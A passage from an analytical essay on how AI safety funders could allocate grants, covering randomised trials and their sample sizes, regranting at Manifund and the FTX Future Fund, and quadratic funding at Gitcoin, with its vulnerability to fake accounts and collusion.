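The obvious way to find out which mechanism is best would be to split applications between two of them at random and count the hits. Let p be the hit rate under one mechanism and q the rate under the other. The usual standards accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and demand an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of grants needed is then

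grants under each mechanism = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 7.85 comes from the two standards. The terms in square brackets measure how much luck affects each group's results. The difference between the mechanisms is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of grants needed. If one mechanism produces hits 5 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the numerator is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09), or 1.08, and the denominator is 0.0025. That gives about 430 grants under each mechanism, or 860 in all.

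Even the Long-Term Future Fund has only ever made about that many grants. Doubling the hit rate would also be a very large improvement, and smaller ones take more grants to detect. In the earlier example, choosing by weak scores instead of by lot raised the rate from 5 to about 6.6 per cent, and detecting that difference would take about 3,350 grants under each mechanism. AI safety funders make too few grants to settle the question this way. They would also have to agree on what counts as a hit and wait for the hits to appear.

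Larger fields have the same problem. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical trial comparing a lottery with ordinary panel decisions at a large British health research programme. The trial would need 264 funded studies from 1,320 applications to detect a moderate improvement in benefit to patients. Making the awards would take more than seven years, and the results would arrive about 17 years after the start.

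### Tests that a small field could run

A trial becomes practical when the outcome is common and arrives early. Suppose a funder draws lots among people who want a first grant to start working on AI safety, and checks a year later whether they are in the field. If 40 per cent of the losers and 60 per cent of the winners are, the trial needs about 95 people in each group, according to the formula. A single round as large as Manifund's in 2026 could supply that many. The trial would measure how many of the winners would have been in the field without a grant, which grantmakers otherwise have to guess, but it wouldn't measure the value of anyone's research.

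The funder can also use the draw to test how well reviewers predict results. It records their scores before the draw, ignores them when choosing among the applications that passed, and later compares them with some graded measure of results, such as blind ratings by outside experts. About 190 grants would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2. If the scores predicted nothing, the funder could stop collecting them. Otherwise, it would know roughly how much worse the results are when it chooses by lottery instead of by score.

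Stafford and colleagues also suggest a shadow experiment, in which the funder decides as usual and then works out what a lottery would have done with the same applications. This costs almost nothing, and no applicant loses a grant because of it. Suppose a grantmaker funds 10 of 100 applications that pass the bar, and 40 come from people the grantmaker already knew. A lottery would give these people four grants on average, and nine or more only about once in a thousand draws. If they received nine, the grantmaker is choosing acquaintances disproportionately, and the funder could look into whether the reason is favouritism or good use of private information. The same check works for topics, countries and universities.

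Drawing lots for grants makes sense only if money is short. If a funder can afford every project above its bar, as New Zealand's council could in 2016 and 2018, a lottery would only turn away good projects. If evaluators are short of time, the funder could instead draw lots for the order in which staff read applications. Applicants at the back of the queue would wait longer through no fault of their own, as some already do. By comparing them with those at the front, the funder could measure how many more people take other jobs or drop their projects for each extra month they wait.

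## Manifund and the FTX Future Fund: budgets for individual regrantors

Regranting leaves nothing to chance and needs no committee, because each budget holder decides alone.

### How a regrant works

Manifund, the platform behind the tally of AI safety funders, has run regranting rounds for the field since 2023. Under the process Manifund described at the launch, a donor pays into its charity, then divides the money among regrantors or lets the staff do so. Each regrantor looks for projects through personal contacts or among proposals posted on the site, decides how much to give and publishes the reasons. Before paying the grant, staff check that it is genuine, legal and within the charity's mission, but they don't judge whether the project is a good idea.

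In 2023 Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. Manifund (2025) reports that the money can now reach a bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation.

Since one person's opinion is enough to fund a project, the main decision is who gets a budget. Manifund looks for people who have backed good projects early, who can spare five hours a month, and who know researchers that larger funders don't. It mostly passes over professional grantmakers, because they can already get money for projects they like. The first 14 regrantors were volunteers with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each.

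Regrantors who choose well are supposed to get larger budgets, but it takes years to learn who chose well. According to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, staff raised two regrantors' budgets by $50,000 each within about a month of the launch. No project could have produced results by then, so the staff were rewarding energy and choices they agreed with.

### The FTX Future Fund's experiment

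The model came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) invited part-time grantmakers to find projects that a large funder would miss. Staff would be less likely to approve grants to organisations that the usual donors already funded.

The FTX Future Fund began with about 20 regrantors in February 2022 and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants, and judged quality partly by whether it later backed the same projects itself. Like the Survival and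 Flourishing Fund's refills for Speculators, this rewards people for guessing what the funder will like.

The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by mid-June its regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, including $11 million for AI. Most of the money went to a few large grants. The 11 grants of at least $500,000 totaled about $23 million, while the 110 grants under $50,000 totaled about $2 million. The largest was $5 million for Elicit, an AI research assistant.

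The staff preferred regranting to the open call they ran at the same time, which had brought in more than 1,700 applications and funded 69. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar, not counting the regrantors' own hours. Most regrants went to opportunities the staff would not otherwise have known about. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended $175,000 for him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm.

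Regrantors differed from the staff more in what they knew than in taste. The staff thought that about 80 per cent of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make on their own judgement, so by that estimate only about a fifth depended on trusting a regrantor over the staff. More than half of the regrantors made no grants, while a few spent their whole budgets and received more.

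These are the fund's own impressions after less than four months, and it thought it was too early to judge the quality of the new projects. It also kept its list of regrantors private, so outsiders couldn't check for conflicts of interest.

The fund planned a systematic review after the trial, but none had appeared when FTX, which had spent its customers' deposits, went bankrupt in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many grants it had promised. Dozens of the regrants had been for people changing career or learning new skills, who seldom have savings to replace a lost salary. Recipients who had already been paid worried that the bankrupt company could ask for its money back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds, agreed to return about $27 million.

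More than a hundred people had been choosing grants for the Future Fund, but all the money depended on one company. Regranting lets more people make decisions, but it doesn't diversify the funding. Manifund's first round had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because one anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of roughly $2 million. A large programme funded with shares in AI companies would have it too.

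### Manifund's record

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects by July 2026. The average grant was about $15,400, and the total was about a sixth of what FTX's regrantors had granted in their first few months.

When it set out to raise money for another year, Manifund (2026) presented six successes.

| Recipient | Sum | What happened next |
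|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, a research group | $143,000 | Merged into Resolution, which won $160 million |
| Robert Long, who studies AI consciousness | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million |
| Neuronpedia and the researcher Joseph Bloom | $27,500 | Built tools for examining the inside of AI models |
| WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models | $190,000 | Became a standard test for methods that make models forget such knowledge |
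| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000 | Grew from a part-time operation to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Grew from eight people to about forty |

Together these grants cost about $740,000, or 14 per cent of the programme. Since big successes are rare, it's reasonable for Manifund to point to its best grants, but its method of choosing them was not very rigorous. A staff member asked Claude to rank all the grants in retrospect, then presented the first five and the eighth. No other funder has ranked its grants in the same way, so nobody can say whether six apparent successes from 331 grants is a high rate.

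Apollo is the weakest example, because it already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Long's grant is more impressive relative to its size. He was unsure whether to ask for money, and $7,200 let him spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs.

### Timaeus, from $143,000 to $160 million

In the summer of 2023, a small team led by Jesse Hoogland applied on Manifund for funding to spend six months testing developmental interpretability. This is the idea that neural networks change abruptly at certain points in training and that these changes could help explain what forms inside them. The team promised evidence on whether the idea was worth pursuing, not a finished method. They had no other funding secured but had sent similar requests to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

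Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave the most. He had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew more about him than a stranger could learn from the application form. Ryan Kidd of MATS, Rachel Weinberg of Manifund, and Marcus Abramovitch, who later disputed that there was a shortage of grantmakers, also contributed. The total was $143,200.

The group launched as Timaeus in October 2023 and received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn. On its second visit to Manifund, it asked for $670,000 to carry out four projects and received $80,680, according to its *Final update and close-out* (2026). It never started one of the projects and did not build the detector proposed in another, although some of the work fed into later papers. In 2025 Coefficient gave Timaeus grants of $2 million and $1.5 million. Timaeus merged with researchers from the UK AI Security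 Institute to form Resolution in June 2026, and Coefficient's $160 million followed in July.

### Did the stake grow 53-fold?

*When you donate can matter more than where* (Manifund, 2026) treats the $143,000 that regrantors gave Timaeus as if it were an investment. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all donors in 2023. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole programme has cost.

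Crediting Timaeus with 20 per cent is cautious, since four of the seven founders Resolution names came from Timaeus and Manifund thought half the credit could be fair. Other parts of the calculation are generous. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs.

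The comparison with investing also leaves out dilution. When a company raises money by selling new shares, earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year. If that fraction was 20 per cent, each of the next three years' rounds would have reduced the 2023 donors' stake by a fifth, leaving them with 51 per cent of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

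| Assumptions | Value of the $143,000 stake |
|---|---|
| Manifund's own | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets half the credit instead of a fifth | $19.1M |
| Only the certain $108M counts | $5.15M |
| Timaeus sells 20 per cent of itself each year | $3.9M |
| Only $108M counts, and Timaeus sells 20 per cent each year | $2.6M |

Whether the grant repays the programme therefore depends on choices that nobody can check. A more basic problem is that the final figure is a donation. Resolution has only begun its research, and if that research fails, Coefficient will have lost $160 million, but the regrantors' 53-fold return will not change. Coefficient's decision is some evidence that Timaeus did good work, since Coefficient's staff had funded the group before and knew it well. But the size of the donation also reflects how much money Coefficient now has to spend.

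The calculation also credits Timaeus's whole success to its early donors. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review written for Manifund, thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have got its other funding anyway. By Manifund's own numbers, the grant repays the programme only if there was at least a 68 per cent chance that Timaeus would have failed without it (5.2 / 7.6), and nobody involved has suggested the chance was that high.

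Hoogland says the money let the team start months earlier, and that the regrantors' public endorsement probably helped it win later grants. If the regrantors brought Timaeus's work forward by three of the 34 months before the merger, a proportional share of the $7.6 million is roughly $670,000. That is well short of $5.2 million but still nearly five times what the regrantors spent, so the grant looks very good even on a sceptical reading. The endorsement is harder to value. If it persuaded later funders, their grants partly resulted from the regrantors' opinion and aren't independent evidence that it was right.

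The argument also has a gap as a case for regranting in particular. Manifund treats all of a year's donations as one round, so its formula gives no credit for donating first. By the same formula, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $455,000, which came later and through a slower process, would now be worth about $24 million. The calculation shows that 2023 was a good time to back Timaeus, whatever mechanism a donor used.

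Manifund would like early donors to profit from such successes so that they can fund more projects. One commenter proposed a simple version, in which a large funder's grant includes enough to repay the small funder that went first. This would encourage small funders to move quickly on projects that Coefficient will probably like, instead of holding back because Coefficient might pay. But they would then be finding projects on Coefficient's behalf, and a regrantor who backed good work that Coefficient disliked would run out of money.

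### Grants that Manifund thought fitted poorly

Few funders publish a list of their own doubtful grants. Richardson discussed three, while stressing that the recipients might be excellent.

| Recipient | Regrantor | Sum | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for a new benchmark | Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | The plan was confidential, and the benchmark might help companies build more capable AI |
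| Center for AI Safety, for a publication | Dan Hendrycks | $250,000 | Hendrycks runs the organisation |
| SaferAI, for general support | Adam Gleave | $100,000 | Inexperienced leaders were expanding quickly |

The three grants totalled $550,000, almost a fifth of what regrantors had given before the 2025 cycle. Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, noticed that they were all large sums from a single, very busy regrantor to organisations that already had money. A donor who admires such an organisation can give to it directly.

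A rule against such grants would fit the purpose of regranting, but it would have ruled out one of Manifund's six successes. The $190,000 for the WMDP test also came from Hendrycks alone. When Manifund told him about the review, he objected that his publication was only a few weeks old and that the WMDP grant had similar features but had had more time to prove itself.

Gleave defended the SaferAI grant on other grounds. SaferAI was one of very few AI policy groups with any influence in the EU. It couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, which limited its funding options, so it could still have a funding gap even with several donors.

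### Do regrantors really bet differently?

In the cycle that ran from spring 2025 to June 2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2.0 million.

| Size of grant | Number | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 or less | 72 | about $0.18M | 9% |
| More than $5,000 and less than $50,000 | 64 | about $0.96M | 48% |
| $50,000 or more | 10 | about $0.85M | 43% |

The largest recipient was Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Five regrantors gave it $365,000 in February 2026, about 18 per cent of the cycle's money. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, gave $200,000 of that and had asked Forethought to apply. Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave another $100,000 and wrote that Forethought had strongly influenced his own research. These are good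 reasons for a grant, but the five regrantors, who had separate budgets, all chose an organisation that at least two of them already knew well.

Regrantors also see each other's choices, because Manifund publishes every grant with the reasons for it. Manifund counts this as a benefit and notes that Weinberg and Kidd backed Timaeus on the strength of Hubinger's grant and endorsement. Reviewers in Lane's experiments similarly moved their scores towards other people's. When four regrantors fund the same project, then, three of them may be relying on the judgment of the first. Sometimes regrantors all hold back instead. Chen recalled a game of chicken over Timaeus and Apollo, in which everyone thought the group was obviously good but nobody wanted to spend their own budget on it.

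Some regrantors have tried to avoid both problems. In 2023 Joel Becker deliberately left promising but obvious projects to other funders and looked for people who were too obscure, too small or too political for them. He reports in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he was the first donor for nearly all of his eight grants, and that three recipients, including Long, would not have asked anyone for money without him. Another grant went to ChinaTalk, which had struggled to find donors because, he thought, philanthropists were afraid to fund work related to China.

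Becker had expected his large network to be his advantage, but only one of the eight grants came from asking people he knew for suggestions. He thought a $50,000 budget was too small for the most interesting suggestions, such as a person who ought to found an organisation.

The 2025 list also includes projects that would have struggled to get a committee's approval, such as $100,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, $10,000 for a musical, and $80,000 for research on how AI systems should reason about other agents they can never contact. Two of the four regrantors who gave to Lightcone Infrastructure said it had trouble getting money from the usual sources. Regrantors do fund risky projects that large funders avoid, but they also fund well-known organisations, and ten large grants totalled more than four times as much as the 72 smallest combined.

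The mix of grants depends heavily on a few people. Nanda and Becker together directed about 40 per cent of the cycle's money. Three of the ten regrantors whom Manifund first announced for 2025 made none of its 146 grants. A donor who wants variety should therefore count only the regrantors who make grants, and could cap the share of each budget that goes to projects with other backers.

### Regrantors with an interest in the result

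Hubinger's grant to Hoogland, his former student, shows why conflicts of interest are hard to remove from regranting. Teaching Hoogland gave Hubinger private information with which to judge him, but also a reason to be generous. By October Hubinger was also an adviser to Timaeus. In May 2026 Nanda gave $19,000 to a MATS project that has his first name in its title.

Manifund relies mainly on disclosure. The write-up it publishes with each grant has headings for the donor's doubts, how they chose the amount, and conflicts of interest. Some regrantors go further. In explaining one grant, Kidd listed his positions at MATS and elsewhere, and he funded only part of the project so that others would have to judge it too. But disclosure didn't stop Hendrycks from giving his own organisation a quarter of a million dollars, which a ban on grants to a regrantor's own employer would have prevented.

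Manifund has had the same trouble with its own appointments. In 2023 a commenter objected that Weinberg, who had a $50,000 budget, was Chen's partner and had little experience. Chen replied that the two were married, that his charity's board had advised on hiring her, and that they both needed to make real grants to build a good grantmaking website. Several people thought $10,000 would have been enough for that. Weinberg later co-funded Timaeus, so by Manifund's own measure she was one of its most successful regrantors.

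Regrantors who work at AI companies raise a larger problem, because they can have a conflict of interest when they fund groups that examine their employers' models. Nanda and Perez directed about 28 per cent of the 2025 money. Both gave $10,000 to Transluce, which builds tools that let outsiders examine AI models, including those made by Nanda's and Perez's employers. Hubinger and Tristan Hume, also of Anthropic, helped fund Apollo in 2023, and Apollo has since tested Anthropic's models before release. These grants were small and public, and the regrantors were not giving their own money.

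The last of those conditions is changing. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been company staff with good judgement and little spare cash. Now that their shares are worth a great deal, it wants them to pay part of their own budgets. It has tried this with Leo Gao's programme of very small grants. Anyone with at least $50,000 to give can also join as a self-funded regrantor. Manifund handles the contracts and payments, so donors can support individuals, make loans or invest in companies, whereas most donor-advised funds pay only established charities.

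Manifund (2026) named 34 people it would like as regrantors, six of whom work at Anthropic. Not all 34 had agreed. An Anthropic employee with a self-funded budget could choose and fund a group that inspects Anthropic. A recipient with a policy like METR's would still have to ask where a regrant came from. One remedy would be to let company staff suggest groups that audit AI companies but leave the decision to a regrantor from outside the industry. Public write-ups would then show who suggested a group as well as who paid.

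### Faster and smaller programmes

Regranting is one of several ways to give money quickly. Another is BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants, which its staff award, mostly to people on its courses. According to BlueDot Impact, the first 77 grants totaled just over $50,000, and a typical grant was a few hundred dollars for computing power. The limit per grant is now $10,000.

The blogger Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants with a group of evaluators. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the 2025 round funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6.4 per cent. The grants ranged from $5,000 to $150,000 and covered many causes besides AI. One paid $5,000 for about five thousand AI-written novels in which AI behaves well, in case future models learn from them. When a friend who was also an evaluator won $50,000, Alexander brought in an outside funder to help pay for it. He rejected some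 good applications because his team couldn't examine them in enough depth.

Small funders can overlap as much as large ones. At least three of Alexander's 2025 winners also received Manifund regrants: a project that measures the health of scientific research, one that helps people qualify as organ donors, and one that makes prediction markets easier to use. Manifund handles the payments for ACX Grants, so its regrantors easily come across the same people.

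Fast Grants, which Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu set up in 2020 to fund Covid-19 research, is the best-known example of fast grantmaking on a large scale. It gave out about $50 million and at first promised decisions within 48 hours.

| Programme | Grants | Usual size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 77 | about $650 on average | about five working days |
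| Manifund, 2025 cycle | 146 | about $13,600 on average | can pay within a week |
| FTX regrantors, to June 2022 | 168 | about $185,000 on average | usually 72 hours |
| Fast Grants | about 260 | $10,000 to $500,000 | 48 hours at first |

The founders of Fast Grants surveyed their recipients in 2021, and 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without the grant. Recipients have a reason to say so, and the survey didn't include people who were turned down. Still, more than a third said the grant had not been decisive, even though speed should matter most in emergency research. The grant to Timaeus was not decisive either.

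Large funders can also move quickly. Resolution's $160 million took six weeks from the first conversation with Coefficient to confirmation, about as long as an ordinary investigation there. Regrantors therefore have the greatest advantage over Coefficient on grants too small to justify an investigation.

Granting those sums takes a lot of evaluator time. If the 13 regrantors Manifund counts in its 2025 pool each spent the recommended five hours a month for 15 months, they granted about $2,000 an hour, a tenth of the rate for professional grantmakers. Because the regrantors have other jobs, the programme adds evaluator hours to the field instead of competing for existing ones. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, which is plausible given how little time professionals have for small grants.

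Manifund's claim that regranting is "way more scalable" than a foundation is harder to accept. At the 2025 rate of about $154,000 per regrantor, distributing the $1.85 billion expected for the field in 2026 would take some 12,000 regrantors, several times as many people as work in AI safety. Larger budgets would reduce that number, but Becker expected a regrantor's choices to get worse quickly as the budget grew, because each regrantor comes across only a limited number of good projects. For 2026 Manifund hoped to raise between $2 million and $5 million, and the more ambitious plan would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each.

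## Gitcoin and Manifund's community round: quadratic funding

Quadratic funding lets hundreds or thousands of people choose grants by giving small sums to the projects they like, whereas regranting leaves the choice to a few dozen. A sponsor provides a pool of extra money and decides which projects may take part, and a formula divides the pool based on how much each person gave to each project.

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed the formula for sponsors who want to support useful projects but don't know which ones are useful. It takes the square root of each donation, adds up the roots and squares the sum:

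project's total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the donations from n people, and the total includes them. If a hundred people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 is matching funds. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project gets $100, so there are no matching funds.

Multiplying out the square shows that each pair of donors adds to the match twice the square root of the product of their donations. A hundred donors giving $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2. A project with only one donor has no pairs, so it gets no match.

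Big donors still have influence, though. If someone gives $10,000 on top of the hundred $1 donations, the match rises from $9,900 to $29,900.

### The free-rider problem

Suppose a hundred people use a free software tool, and each extra dollar spent on it is worth 5 cents to each of them. The dollar is worth $5 to the group, but a user who pays it gets only 5 cents back, so everyone waits for somebody else to pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it affects anything that people can use without paying for it.

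Matching increases how much a project receives when someone donates another dollar. If S is the sum of the square roots of all donations to the project, one more dollar from a person who has given c dollars adds about S/√c dollars to its funding. With a hundred equal donors, that is $100, which is worth $5 to a donor who values each dollar the project receives at 5 cents.

Each user therefore keeps giving until an extra dollar for the tool is worth 1 cent to them. That dollar is then worth $1 to the hundred users together, and further spending would cost more than it was worth. The result also holds when donations are unequal, because each donor stops when an extra dollar is worth √c/S dollars to them, and these values add up to $1.

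The proof assumes that donors know what each project is worth to them, care only about their own benefit, and decide independently. It also assumes that nobody has more than one account and that the sponsor pays the whole match. Finally, it assumes that the value of one project doesn't depend on which others get money, and that each extra dollar for a project is worth a little less than the one before. A conference that can't happen below a certain budget violates the last assumption, so Buterin and colleagues suggest letting people withdraw their donations until the project has enough.

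### When the pool is limited

Sponsors can't afford a match that grows with the square of the number of donors, so in practice they scale every match down by the same factor. Suppose three projects have each raised $100 and the pool is $1,000.

| Project | Donations | Full match | Share of the pool | Share if C's donor uses 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people give $1 | $9,900 | $917 | $478 |
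| B | 10 people give $10 | $900 | $83 | $43 |
| C | 1 person gives $100 | $0 | $0 | $478 |

The full matches come to $10,800, so each project gets about 9 cents for every dollar of its full match. Buterin and colleagues show that donors then stop giving when another dollar for a project would still be worth nearly $11 to its supporters. Projects with many more than eleven donors all fall short by about the same factor, so the division of money among them stays roughly right.

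### Fake accounts and helpful friends

The last column of the table shows the formula's main weakness, which is that one donor can pose as many. Someone who splits $100 across a hundred accounts looks like a hundred people giving $1 each, and a sponsor matching in full would owe their project $9,900. With a limited pool, project C collects $478, which reduces the match for A and B. If the donor owns project C, they also get their original $100 back.

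*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimated what this trick would cost in a related system, quadratic voting, where a vote counts for the square root of the money behind it. It replayed past votes in five blockchain-based organisations. The discount was largest at the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, where an attacker with $74,900 spread over many accounts could have matched all the honest votes. The same sum in a single account would have supplied 0.38 per cent of the votes needed. Across the five organisations, fake accounts cut the cost of an attack by a factor of between 1,172 and 4,039. These estimates assume that honest voters would not have turned out in greater numbers to resist, and they don't measure how often anyone has tried such an attack.

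Real people can get a similar result by cooperating. Two friends with $100 each earn no match if each backs only their own project. If both instead give $50 to each project, each project's total is (√50 + √50)², or $200, half of which is match. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes the same swap in quadratic voting, where it multiplies each person's voting power by √2. Identity checks can't prevent this, because both friends are who they say they are.

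Larger conspiracies are less stable. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, a hundred people each put $1,000 into a sham project, collect $1 million from a sponsor who pays a tenth of what the full formula gives, and split it equally for a profit of $9,000 each. A member who secretly pays nothing still gets $9,801, which is $801 more than the profit from paying. Every member has the same temptation, so the group should fall apart unless members can check on each other. Public donation records make that checking easy, and sponsors also use them to look for fraud.

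### Gitcoin's record

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that mostly serves projects around the Ethereum blockchain, has run the main real-world test of the formula since 2019. Companies and foundations fund the matching pools, organisers vet the projects, and anyone can donate during a round. Gitcoin's *GG24 is LIVE* reports that by late 2025 the platform had given more than $67 million to over 5,000 projects in more than 270 rounds.

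The table gives the figures from Gitcoin's *Reflecting on 2024*, Gitcoin's *GG22 Results & Recap* and Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF Giveth Retrospective*.

| Period | Match | Donations | Donors | Match per dollar donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | $8.2M | $2.1M | 141,500 | $3.90 |
| 22nd series of rounds, late 2024 | $1.5M | $294,972 | over 28,000 | $5.09 |
| Two open-source software rounds, October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | 1,286 | $8.18 |

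The typical donor gave only about $15 in all of 2024. Sponsors always provided most of the money, so the donations worked more like votes than funding. Organisers also kept a good deal of control, approving only about 65 per cent of the projects that applied in 2024.

The rounds were expensive to run. According to Gitcoin's own slides, its operating unit spent $4.2 million in 2024, or about 50 cents for each dollar of matching funds. That sum overstates the cost of quadratic funding, because it also covered product development and some of the year's 105 rounds used other formulas. Gitcoin dissolved the unit in mid-2025 to save money. Its October and November 2025 rounds gave out more than $1.8 million through several methods, including quadratic funding. Gitcoin's *2026 strategy* proposes combining grants with investments in a single field.

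*Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by the practitioners dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, counts more than $150 million given through Gitcoin and similar schemes. It lists three basic problems that remain unsolved after six years: when and how to pay out the money, whose preferences should decide, and how to measure what the money achieved. Gitcoin's record is therefore evidence that the quadratic funding formula works at scale, but not that it picked better projects than a committee would have.

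### "A popularity contest"

The people who ran the rounds had mixed opinions of the formula. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteer managers for *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, and six complained, unprompted, that it gave too much to the most popular projects. One said that donors have no time to read every description, so the result depends on how many people can recall a project's name. The same manager thought the problem partly corrected itself, because publicity wins a project money only once or twice before donors notice that nothing has come of it.

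Miller and colleagues argue that quadratic funding can misallocate money because it assumes donors care only about themselves. Suppose one project would benefit two people and another would benefit one person, whose many friends donate to it out of kindness. With more friends, the second project's share of the funding pool grows until the first gets almost nothing.

Their remedy is to match agreement between groups instead of between individuals. At Gitcoin, a group is everyone who gave to a particular project. A project's match grows only when people from two different groups support it, and people in both groups don't count towards that pair.

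Under this rule, a project gets no match if its hundred $1 donors gave to nothing else. Part of the attraction was that this stops one person with a hundred accounts from getting a match for a project, but it also denies a match to a project with a hundred genuine admirers who give nowhere else. One manager pointed out that the rule is also unfair to people who watch the same projects deliver and independently decide to support them. They look like a clique, so their donations get less match.

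Of the 38 rounds that Miller and colleagues counted from late 2023, 32 used the new formula, alone or blended with the old one. All eight managers thought it distributed money better, though half worried that people would participate less if their donations were no longer reliably matched. Weyl helped invent both formulas, so he has a stake in the evaluation, but the managers didn't work for Gitcoin and were free to choose the old formula.

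Organisers now usually combine the discount with identity checks. Giveth, another donation platform, describes its September 2025 round in *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap‑up*. Donors had to either pass an automatic check on their account or reach a score of 15 by collecting "stamps", small pieces of evidence that the account belongs to a distinct person.

The discount can change the results a lot. In one of the open-source rounds that Giveth ran for Gitcoin in October 2025, the Hypercerts Foundation received a $10,312 match with about 23 donors, while Superchain Eco received $10,047 with 82. Giveth reads a high match per donor as a sign of more varied supporters, although Hypercerts had received one of the round's two largest donations.

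### Manifund tries it on effective altruists

In August 2024 Manifund ran a quadratic round for projects that serve the effective altruism movement, with $200,000 from an anonymous donor. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* explains that the organization did so because a handful of grantmakers at places like Open Philanthropy made most of the decisions, and it suspected that local knowledge was getting lost.

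Half the money went to participants to give away, and the other half formed the matching pool. Each participant got $100, plus $100 for each of seven kinds of involvement, such as organising a local group, working full-time for one of the movement's organisations or pledging a tenth of their income to charity. The maximum was $800. About 340 people took part, and one commenter reported that the participants' money ran out within hours.

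Manifund's payment record lists matches for 54 projects, worth $99,230 in total.

| Project | Match |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure (LessWrong) | $24,628 |
| Act I, which studies groups of AI models and people talking together | $14,830 |
| Connect For Animals, a platform for campaigners against factory farming | $14,216 |
| New Roots Institute, which teaches young people about factory farming | $10,071 |
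| The other 50 projects together | $35,485 |

The top four projects took 64 per cent of the pool, while the median project got about $480. Judging by their titles, ten projects were plainly about AI safety, and together they got about $4,100. MATS, Coefficient's favourite example of a hit, got $1,501 of that. The round wasn't meant for AI safety, and many participants probably knew that MATS already had large donors. Still, a researcher seeking money for technical work would have done badly in it.

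In the comments on Manifund's announcement, Austin Chen said quadratic funding is generally vulnerable to collusion and hard to use, and that the round used it partly to interest people in unusual mechanisms. He relied mostly on people's own accounts of their involvement, reasoning that the sums were small and nobody could withdraw the money for themselves. For a later round, he considered asking each person to put in $10 of their own money, which they would lose if they had lied.

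Participants found problems that identity checks wouldn't have solved. One asked whether trading votes was allowed, since most people would think it harmless, and another assumed it was basically fine. A third showed that a fixed pool rewards exaggeration. Suppose three people have $1 each. One likes only project B, one likes only project C, and one likes A and B equally. If the last person splits the dollar, A and B together get 77 per cent of the pool. If that person gives it all to B, B gets 80 per cent, so hiding any liking for A brings more money to the projects they like. The effect is small when each project gets a small part of the pool, but Lightcone alone got a quarter of the pool in this round.

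Some people also gave for reasons the theory doesn't account for. One commenter gave small sums to some volunteer projects partly as encouragement. Manifund let people give to their own projects, and a participant's account, *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, says that most gave themselves nothing while a handful gave themselves everything.

That participant and a partner spent three evenings dividing $600 and were surprised by how often they disagreed. The exercise persuaded them that the movement had a lot of untapped good judgement. He found the animal welfare proposals much more convincing than the AI ones, which seemed less well prepared. He suggested that the best AI projects already had money from elsewhere, and said he was fairly sceptical about the danger from AI.

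The organisers' own conclusions are harder to find. Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* reported in October 2024 that grants were going out and promised a write-up "someday". It also said that the investor Marc Andreessen had given $32,000 to one of the projects, more than any project received from the pool.

### Would it suit AI safety?

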